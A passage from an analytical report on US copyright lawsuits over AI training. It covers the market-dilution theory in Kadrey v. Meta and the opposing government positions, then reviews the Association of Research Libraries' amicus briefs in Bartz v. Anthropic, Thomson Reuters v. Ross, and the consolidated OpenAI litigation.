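Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that his decision meant only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered evidence for the right one. He thought the right argument was market dilution, the theory that AI harms authors by filling the market with competing works, even if none of them copies a protected sentence. He called this "indirect substitution," as when someone buys an AI-written romance instead of a human author's. He expected the theory to succeed often, and wrote that in many circumstances training without permission would be illegal. According to the US Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, he also expected the harm to vary with the type of work.

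The first and fourth factors are usually linked because a transformative use serves a different purpose from the original and so normally competes little with it. A language model can be a new kind of tool and still dilute the market by producing books that compete with those it was trained on. Bruni (2026) argues in *Training on Trial* that AI training therefore unsettles this traditional link.

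The main objection is that copyright has never protected authors from competition as such. Authors Alliance, in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), pointed out that *Campbell* limited market harm to substitution and that Chhabria admitted he had no earlier case to rely on. Alsup had dismissed the worry by comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces more competing books. Chhabria thought this a poor comparison, because teaching children to write does not let one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. When law professors supporting the authors compared training to a person reading a book, he rejected that comparison too, even though doing so helped Meta.

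Two parts of the federal government have taken opposite sides. In its May 2025 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the Copyright Office took a position close to the one Chhabria reached a month later. According to the National Law Review, the Office found that many uses of works by AI models are probably transformative, but that using works commercially to compete with the originals is unlikely to be fair, and that market dilution counts against AI companies. The Office also rejected the idea that training is inherently non-expressive, because models learn how authors select and arrange words. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs* accused the Office of confusing training a model with later using it to make similar works.

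In September 2026 the US Department of Justice made much the same criticism of Chhabria in *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), addressed to the New York judge hearing the suits by The New York Times and others against OpenAI. The Department argued that training shows the public nothing, so it can't substitute for anything, and that a model's answers count as market harm only if they are substantially similar to the original. It cited Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked and didn't owe him a fee for every book she later published. This example has the same weakness as Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren, since Didion was one writer. The Department also has its own interests here, and said openly that it wants the American AI industry to lead the world.

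The Department's reading of the Google ruling is only half convincing. Leval did examine the search function, the snippets and the libraries' copies one at a time, and the Department concluded from this that a court should judge training without regard to what the model later produces. But Leval judged the scanning by the services Google built on it, not as a separate use that showed nothing to anyone, and the limits on snippets were central to his decision. If courts follow that approach, they will have to judge the copies used in training partly by the model's output.

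Sag agrees with most of the Department's argument but finds it "a little bit too categorical". He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces stories that closely reproduce J. K. Rowling's characters, plots and wording. He argues that it would be artificial to say these stories reveal nothing about the copying behind them. He doesn't extend this argument to a general model that repeats part of an article under abnormal conditions. His view seems closer to Leval's reasoning than the Department's does, and it would still protect most training.

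Sag (2026) raised another objection to market dilution in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, submitted to the same court in support of neither side. He called it a speculative, collective harm that individual copyrights are poorly suited to address. If a developer removed one novel from the training data, the model would produce just as many competing novels as before, so it's hard to say what harm came from copying that one. The difficulty with this argument is that courts applying the fourth factor also consider what would happen if everyone copied in the same way, which is a question about collective harm. Sag accepted that a narrower form of indirect substitution might count in some cases.

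### The rights holders' replies

Publishers and authors say that the scanning rulings don't apply to AI, because Google gave people information about books, while a language model produces text that competes with those books. Jacqueline Charlesworth (2025), a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argues that generative AI companies are trying to profit from authors' creative expression, which the defendants in the earlier technology cases were not. The Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and media companies, told the court in the OpenAI case that earlier rulings may be instructive but do not dictate the result, even for similar technologies.

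This is the best of their arguments, and Chhabria accepted part of it. It shows that the Google ruling doesn't decide the AI cases, but not that training isn't fair use. Sag replies that Alsup and Chhabria made no new rule but applied the principle behind the earlier cases, under which copying is fair if it doesn't communicate the original expression to a new audience and causes no significant market harm. A developer can also limit what its model repeats, as Google limited its snippets. Such limits address the complaint about copied passages but not the one about AI-written books that copy no passages, which is why so much now depends on market dilution.

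The Copyright Alliance also argues that *Warhol* "significantly undermined" the older fair use decisions. The authors' supporters had already relied heavily on *Warhol* in the Meta case, according to Law360's *Backers Of Meta, Authors Clash Over Fair Use In AI Training*. But the *Warhol* majority quoted Leval's Google opinion with approval, and Alsup and Chhabria have both since found training transformative. The Justice Department even uses *Warhol* to argue for considering training separately from output. The ruling could weaken the fair use defense more for a specialized model, because Chhabria suggested that training would be less transformative if a developer designed its model to produce works that compete with the originals.

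The Second Circuit's later decisions are more of a threat. In 2018 it ruled against TVEyes, a service that recorded television broadcasts and let its clients search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court found that the clips went beyond what Google Books allowed, though the search function was not in dispute. The Internet Archive ruling left the HathiTrust and Google decisions intact, but its treatment of evidence could hurt AI companies. The judges in that case inferred harm without a sales study, while Chhabria refused to infer it when the authors suing Meta had no evidence of dilution. A judge in New York might be more willing to infer harm, although it's easier to do so from a free copy of the same book than from a large number of different books.

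Finally, rights holders say that a licensing market now exists. In 2012 the libraries and EFF could argue that there was no way to buy licenses for millions of books. The Copyright Alliance now lists agreements between AI companies and the Associated Press, Axel Springer, Getty Images and large record labels, as well as an August 2026 agreement involving Princeton University Press. Four trade groups warned that broad fair use rulings would hold back this market, as Publishers Weekly reported in *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026).

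Sag answers that these deals cover a tiny fraction of the text that leading models need, and that many of them are for access to a particular collection. The Justice Department adds that only the largest companies might be able to afford general licensing. Neither point explains why a company shouldn't pay for the books that it can license. The Second Circuit gave a stronger answer in HathiTrust, which Chhabria repeated in Kadrey, that an owner has no right to fees for a transformative use. That answer depends entirely on the first factor. In Texaco, the Second Circuit counted lost photocopying fees because the copying was not transformative and a clearinghouse already sold licenses for it. If an appeals court decides that training is not transformative either, the licenses that AI companies have signed will become evidence against them.

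## What ARL has filed in AI training lawsuits

ARL has filed amicus briefs in three lawsuits over AI training, each time with ALA and on the side of the AI company. The first two are from 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, ARL and its partners objected to a class action. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, they argued that the legal summaries Ross had copied deserved little or no copyright protection. Neither brief argued that training a chatbot is fair use. The third brief, from autumn 2026, supports OpenAI and Microsoft in a case where the judge has been asked to rule on fair use directly.

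### Bartz v. Anthropic

In July 2025, a few weeks after his fair use ruling, Judge Alsup allowed three writers to sue on behalf of everyone who owned the rights to the pirated books Anthropic had downloaded. A class action like this binds people who never took part in the case. Alsup wrote in the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* that the suit "exemplifies the classic litigation that should be certified as a representative action", because Anthropic had wronged all the owners in the same way.

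The class covered the owners of some 7 million books. Damages can reach $150,000 per work infringed, so even a small fraction of the maximum would have come to tens of billions of dollars. A defendant normally can't appeal until a case ends, but Rule 23(f) of the federal civil rules lets an appeals court choose to review a class certification early. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to do so. It complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle regardless of the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025).

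ARL, ALA, EFF, Authors Alliance and the consumer group Public Knowledge filed in support of Anthropic's request on August 7. Libraries had reason to object to the class because those that digitize their collections have struggled to find out who owns the books, as the groups explained in Authors Alliance's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). A 1978 anthology, for example, might have a publisher that has since been sold twice, one chapter whose rights have gone back to its author, another whose author has died, and contracts that don't mention digital copies. The groups said that Alsup had certified the class with almost no inquiry into what the books were, who had written them or what licenses applied.

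They also objected that the owners did not all want the same thing. Many academic authors want their work to circulate widely, and some support its use in AI research. In the summary of the brief published by Authors Alliance (2025), the groups argued that the three writers' interests were "antagonistic" to those of many people they now represented. The groups also warned that Anthropic would probably have to settle, which would leave the legal questions about AI unanswered.

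The groups said the case closely resembled the Google Books suit, which was also a class action, covered some 20 million books, and went through several attempts at a settlement. Academic authors who later founded Authors Alliance had opposed certifying a class in that suit. The library associations had been more open to the 2008 settlement, even though it would have bound huge numbers of absent authors, possibly because it offered libraries access to the scanned books. Libraries would get nothing from a payment by Anthropic to authors.

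The Authors Guild and three other writers' organizations asked the Ninth Circuit to reject Anthropic's request. According to the Authors Guild, they stressed in their August 21 brief that Anthropic had taken the books from pirate libraries on a large scale. They dismissed the ownership problems as hypothetical. The libraries' experience suggests that those problems were real, but a court can sort out many of them when owners claim their money. Few writers could afford to sue Anthropic alone, so without a class most would probably have received nothing. Alsup had also refused to certify a class for the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned, according to Mondaq's *Judge Certifies Authors Copyright Class Action Against Anthropic*, so his order didn't cover the kind of copying that most resembles what libraries do.

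The other four briefs supporting Anthropic came from technology trade associations and policy groups, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic supported by amici briefs in 9th Circuit*. On August 12, a member of ACRL's AI interest group asked colleagues what they thought of the libraries' brief supporting Anthropic, in *Your Insights needed on the Bartz v. Anthropic Brief* (2025).

Anthropic and the writers agreed to settle in late August, before the Ninth Circuit decided whether to hear the appeal. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The libraries and their partners had predicted a settlement, and the size of the class probably pushed Anthropic towards one. But Anthropic also faced a December trial over pirated copies that Alsup had already found were not fair use. The final list of books was far shorter than 7 million,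 partly because it left out duplicates and books without a timely copyright registration. Registration records name an owner, so this requirement probably removed many of the hardest cases the libraries had in mind. No appeals court ruled on their objection or on Alsup's view of training.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a subscription service for legal research. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a rival search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from about ten million court opinions. It did not write its own text and never showed users a headnote.

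Ross used the headnotes in training. It hired a company called LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions. LegalEase's writers labeled the passages "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant" to teach the program what a good answer looked like. They used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. This account comes from Montgomery-Reeves's (2026) appeals court opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*.

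Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross shut down early the next year. Judge Stephanos Bibas at first left the main questions to a jury, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. Thomson Reuters had sued over 21,787, and Bibas left the rest for trial, according to the ABA Journal. He compared a headnote editor to a sculptor, who creates something by choosing what to cut away.

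Bibas decided the second fair use factor for Ross because the headnotes were not very creative, and the third because Ross's product didn't display them. He gave more weight to the first and fourth factors, which favored Thomson Reuters because Ross had copied for profit and meant to compete with Westlaw. He then let Ross appeal to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, on whether the headnotes were original and whether the copying was fair.

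EFF wrote the brief that ARL and ALA signed on September 26, 2025. The other signers were Public Knowledge, the Internet Archive and Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that puts laws online for free. They began from the rule that nobody can own a judge's opinion, and a publisher can own what it adds only if the addition is at least slightly creative. The signers argued that finding a case's holding, the point of law it decides, usually involves no creative choice because the holding is obvious to any lawyer. They also relied on the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect words that can't be separated from the idea they express.

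EFF and its co-signers used *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court decision on libel, as their example. The Court wrote of a "profound national commitment" to "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open" debate about public affairs. Westlaw's headnote begins "There is a national commitment", dropping "profound", and repeats the rest of the sentence almost word for word. By the signers' count, Thomson Reuters changed only four words, though that count seems to ignore the opening of the Court's sentence, which Westlaw also cut. Lexis, a Westlaw competitor, uses the same passage in its own headnote, and 1,117 cases on Westlaw have quoted or cited the passage.

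The example shows that some headnotes contain almost nothing original. It is much weaker as an argument against Bibas's ruling, because he chose the 2,243 headnotes partly for how much they differed from the opinions they summarized. Those headnotes were under seal, and the signers acknowledged that they didn't know whether the *Sullivan* headnote was among them. It probably wasn't, since Bibas's comparison was meant to exclude near-copies of the opinions.

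Second, the signers argued that the use was fair even if the headnotes had some copyright protection. They said the headnotes' factual nature, which courts consider under the second fair use factor, should decide the question because the public needs access to the law. Bibas had agreed that this factor favored Ross but wrote that it "matters less than the others". The signers cited rulings that allowed people to post technical standards once governments had made them part of the law. The comparison is imperfect because a building code adopted as law is itself the law, while a lawyer can read an opinion without Westlaw's summary of it.

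The brief did not rely on the book-scanning rulings. Its table of authorities lists neither *HathiTrust* nor *Authors Guild v. Google*, and its citations to "Google" refer to *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that allowed Google to copy part of a programming interface. Other supporters of Ross did use the book-scanning precedents. Authors Alliance, the Foundation for American Innovation, technology trade associations and a group of law professors argued that the training was highly transformative, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Diverse Amici Support ROSS at the Third Circuit* (2025). The libraries stated a narrower interest in the case, which was that their members rely on free access to the law to preserve it and make it available.

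Twelve briefs supported Thomson Reuters, from filers including Disney, news publishers and LexisNexis. LawNext, a legal technology news site, summarized their arguments. Standards organizations said that the rule against owning the law covers only what judges and legislators write, not a private editor's commentary. LexisNexis had a good answer to the *Sullivan* example. It said that its editors and Westlaw's often write different headnotes for the same case. If so, writing a headnote involves real choices, even if a famous sentence leaves little room for them. The film studios added that Ross could have written its own summaries from the public opinions.

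In April 2026, the Third Circuit gave the libraries some reason for hope when it found that a website was likely to win its fair use defense for copying building codes that had become law (Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026)). The LCA had filed a brief supporting the website. The court then ordered both parties in the Ross case to explain what effect, if any, the decision had on their appeal (the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026)).

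At the June 11 hearing, however, the judges were skeptical of both arguments the libraries had made. Judge Emil Bove said that "there is discretion" even in a headnote that Ross called a "straight copy". Judge Felipe Restrepo asked Ross's lawyer whether he could win with only the second and third fair use factors. The lawyer also conceded that Ross and Westlaw were "at some level" the same for someone looking for a case (Ritti and Whitford, 2026, *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*).

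The court ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29, in the first decision by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes had a "creative spark" and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose while hoping to compete directly with Westlaw. The libraries lost on both points. Citing Google Books would probably not have changed the result, since other supporters of Ross had cited it.

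In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen criticized the court's treatment of merger, an issue the libraries had also raised. Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on December 2, and Ross now plans to take the case to the Supreme Court, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

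### In re OpenAI

The OpenAI litigation combines more than a dozen suits by authors, news organizations and other publishers before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the main claims without a trial, including whether training on copyrighted books and articles is fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that ARL's brief backs OpenAI and Microsoft. It lists ARL, ALA and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group for the electronics industry, under a single docket number, which suggests a joint brief.

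ARL's choice of side is consistent with the LCA's view since 2023 that training is generally fair use. Its co-signer, the Consumer Technology Association, is more surprising. The association had also supported Anthropic in *Bartz*, but in a separate brief with other trade groups. This time ARL's partners from that case, EFF, Public Knowledge and Authors Alliance, filed separately. EFF and Authors Alliance argued against the theory of market dilution, but their arguments can't be attributed to the libraries.

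Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on November 6. Of these, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and eight neither, according to Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. She thinks 56 is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. At least 44 of the briefs discuss market dilution, but Stein has less evidence on that question than he might have had, because in October he struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones. He did so after OpenAI accused the study's author of failing to disclose a funding conflict. The author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs didn't oppose OpenAI's request, according to Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

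The parties' final briefs were due on November 6, with oral argument to follow. Stein also has yet to certify a proposed class of book owners that includes the novelists George R. R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. If he does, the objections ARL raised in *Bartz* could come up again.

### Cases where ARL has not filed

ARL has not filed in several other prominent AI cases. In June 2026, the Library Copyright Alliance's list of briefs included *Bartz* and *Ross* but not *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which EFF had filed, or *Concord v. Anthropic*, the music publishers' suit over song lyrics. EFF later filed alone in *Concord* (*Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). In the authors' case against Databricks and MosaicML, EFF filed with Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Neither brief lists a library association on its cover.

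The list also includes a March 2026 brief in *Emmerich v. Particle Media*, a newspaper publisher's suit against the company behind the NewsBreak app. This appears to be the brief on web links that Klosek described and should not be counted as an AI training filing. The LCA's notice, *Emmerich v. Particle Media Amicus Brief*, says only that the alliance and five other groups supported the defendant, and doesn't mention AI.
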